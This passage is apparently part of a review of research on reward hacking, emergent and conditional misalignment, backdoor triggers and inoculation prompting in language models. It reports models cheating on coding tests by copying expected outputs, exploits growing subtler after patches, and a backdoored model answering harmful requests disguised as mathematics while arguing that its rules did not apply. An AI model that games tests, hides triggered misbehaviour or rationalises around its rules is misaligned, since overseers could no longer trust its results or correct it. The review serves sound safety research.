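The penalty helped less in situations it did not cover. On HumanEval, a coding benchmark, the model cheated in other ways, such as copying expected outputs from the visible tests. Without a penalty, 38% of the solutions that passed those tests involved cheating. The largest penalty reduced this to 15%, still above the original model's 3%.

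Developers can also miss some violations within the training tasks. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) uses toy environments in which a monitor caught one version of a hack and missed another. The researchers tuned these environments so that penalties would fail to suppress the version the monitor missed. Their alternative to penalties confines what the model learns from flagged examples to a separate part of the network, which developers can then remove. This reduced hacking to zero, but in one environment the hack rate was about 60% when the researchers swapped which cases the monitor could detect.

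*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) describes a similar problem when developers patch loopholes one at a time. Over 100 rounds, many patches blocked the visible form of an exploit but left its mechanism intact, and later exploits became subtler. This is persistent bias rather than lock-in, because the exploits still earned reward.

### How far a little corrective training goes

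Many experiments on reversing bad behaviour first induce it by training on bad examples instead of through mistaken rewards. They study emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow kind of harmful answer makes a model give harmful or deceptive answers to unrelated questions.

In *Correct, Don't Delete*, Epifano (2026) fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model on equal numbers of bad medical answers and ordinary chat answers, then trained copies of it for 107 more steps on different data. The table gives the share of misaligned answers to 56 standard questions.

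| Further training | Misaligned answers (%) |
| --- | --- |
| None | 28.5 |
| Ordinary chat | 14.9 |
| Correct answers to other medical questions | 2.5 |
| Correct answers to questions from the bad data | 2.4 |

The original model's rate was about 0.5%, so a short correction removed roughly 93% of the increase. The corrected model's medical answers still scored 10.5 points lower than the original model's on a 100-point scale. Epifano tested only one length of correction, so it is unclear whether a longer one would remove the remaining differences.

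Other results suggest that correction can be even faster. Epifano cites an experiment in which Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues took a version of GPT-4o that had been trained on insecure code and realigned it in at most 35 steps, using either secure code or correct health advice.

Such rapid recoveries can be misleading. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a model on bad financial advice, then good advice, then bad advice again. Just 40 good examples seemed to realign the model, and it then stayed aligned when the bad advice returned. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers matched their lengths, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and the bad advice could misalign the model again. A difference in length is less likely to explain Epifano's result, because the corrected answers were close in length to the originals.

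Corrections may also fail to last. Anthropic tested automated fixes for ten alignment failures but did not check whether the gains last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. Epifano likewise does not establish whether the repair lasts through further training.

Later training can also make a fault worse if it contains no evidence about which answers are right. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) studies what happens when models with known faults are trained to behave more consistently. Two of the training methods lowered reward hacking by 55 and 49 percentage points, but they raised sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, by 19 and 10 points.

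### Behaviour that survives behind a cue

A model that passes the usual tests may still misbehave when a prompt resembles the training data that caused the misbehaviour. Dubiński and colleagues call this conditional misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code, then on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless chat. After 10,000 examples, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers to standard questions. With a system prompt to format answers like code, 0.41% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none of the original model's.

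This remainder is small. The researchers sampled 800 answers from each of three training runs, so 0.41% is only about ten answers. The remainder is also weak evidence of lock-in, because more chat training reduced the rate and the chat examples did not include code-like prompts. A stronger test would be to continue the correction with code-like prompts and check whether the difference disappeared.

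Mixing good and bad examples from the start left much more misaligned behaviour. When insecure code made up 20% of the training data, GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers stayed below 0.4% on standard questions but was 22.3% with the code-like prompt. In another experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes and contained a poisonous ingredient. The model then gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. It had learned to behave differently in contexts that resembled the bad examples.

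Mistaken rewards can produce the same pattern when only some users give them. Eshuijs and colleagues trained 11 models with simulated users, half of whom gave high ratings to responses that encouraged harmful choices or flattered their political views. Models could learn to target these users and behave better with the rest. Larger models did this less than smaller ones in a therapy setting, but more in a general advice setting.

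In a backdoor study, by contrast, researchers deliberately teach a model to misbehave only when it sees a trigger. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained a 20-billion-parameter model this way, rewarding it for answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems and penalising it for answering the same requests in plain form. After 60 steps, it gave seriously harmful answers to 82% of rewritten requests, up from 8%, but its behaviour on plain requests hardly changed. In a separate experiment without a deliberate trigger, they trained the same model on coding tasks it could pass by cheating, and its rate of cheating on new tasks rose from 3% to 38%.

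If a backdoor survives safety training, that is only weak evidence that mistakenly rewarded behaviour would survive too. Backdoor training rewards the model for behaving well without the trigger, so later training on ordinary prompts may have little to correct. A flawed evaluator usually creates no such contrast between prompts, though the fish recipes show that an ordinary mixture of good and bad data can create one by accident.

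### Changing how training frames the behaviour

Inoculation prompting is meant to limit the damage while the flawed reward is still in use. During training, developers add an instruction that presents the bad behaviour as acceptable in that setting, and they remove the instruction afterwards. They hope the model will not generalise from hacking a test to misbehaving elsewhere.

Jose and Stastny (*Shallow Beliefs*, 2026) tested this on a 70-billion-parameter model, using 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests. They scored wider misbehaviour by averaging ten measures, including whether the model would use blackmail or frame a colleague. Without inoculation, runs that learned to hack scored between 0.25 and 0.36, higher than runs that did not. With inoculation, the model still learned to hack, but its average score was very similar to that of models that never learned to hack.

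The framing had to be part of the reinforcement learning. Jose and Stastny also trained models before this stage on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws. These models gave favourable answers when asked about hacking, but after learning to hack they scored between 0.37 and 0.55, worse than every run without the documents. The researchers suggest that such documents can create new associations but do not easily override an existing one, such as the link between hacking and misbehaviour.

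The evidence for inoculation is also mixed. Jose and Stastny note that Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit in the models they tested. In the arithmetic puzzles, Khalifa and colleagues found that inoculation nearly eliminated cheating once they removed the instruction. But early in training it lowered the share of puzzles solved correctly, and that share only partly recovered. Reward penalties preserved the model's ability better.

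The instruction can also become a cue for the unwanted behaviour. Dubiński and colleagues used a dataset that plants a hidden persona: the model claims to be Hitler when a question has a particular format. Without inoculation, the model made this claim in 31% of answers. Inoculation reduced this to 1% or less in most runs, but when the researchers used the inoculation prompt again at test time, the rate was nearly 100%. In some runs, even a prompt that told the model never to adopt unexpected characters brought the persona back.

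The risk may be smaller in reinforcement learning, where a model trains on its own answers. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on wrong trivia answers with an inoculation prompt, then repeated the exact prompt at test time. This made 21.6% of its answers misaligned when another model had written the training data, and 11.6% when GPT-4.1 had written it. Prompts with similar wording had no observed effect when GPT-4.1 had written the data.

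Teaching good behaviour before the flawed reward appears gives less protection. Khursheed and colleagues first trained their model on a written set of rules that included avoiding harm and never gaming an evaluation. This slowed the planted behaviour. After 60 steps, 60% of answers were harmful instead of 82%, but after 120 steps the difference had almost gone. The model still learned to cheat on coding tasks. In 92% of its harmful answers, its reasoning included an argument that the rules did not apply, for example because a weapon was small.

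The effects of early training can last longer when later training does not directly reward violations. In *Safety Training Persists Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, Plaut (2026) used DPO to train agents first for safety and then for helpfulness. Training for helpfulness alone produced a much less safe agent, but when safety training came first, its effects persisted through the helpfulness training. Good effects of early training can therefore survive later training, as bad ones can.

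Developers can also correct bad examples before training begins. Epifano fine-tuned a model on a mixture that included 605 examples of reward hacking, which raised its score on a hacking test from 20.9 to 63.5. Deleting a quarter of those examples made almost no difference, but replacing them with honest solutions to the same tasks lowered the score by 21 points. Khalifa and colleagues prevented cheating by deletion alone, but they deleted every cheating example. A developer who can find only some of the bad examples may therefore gain more from correcting them than deleting them.
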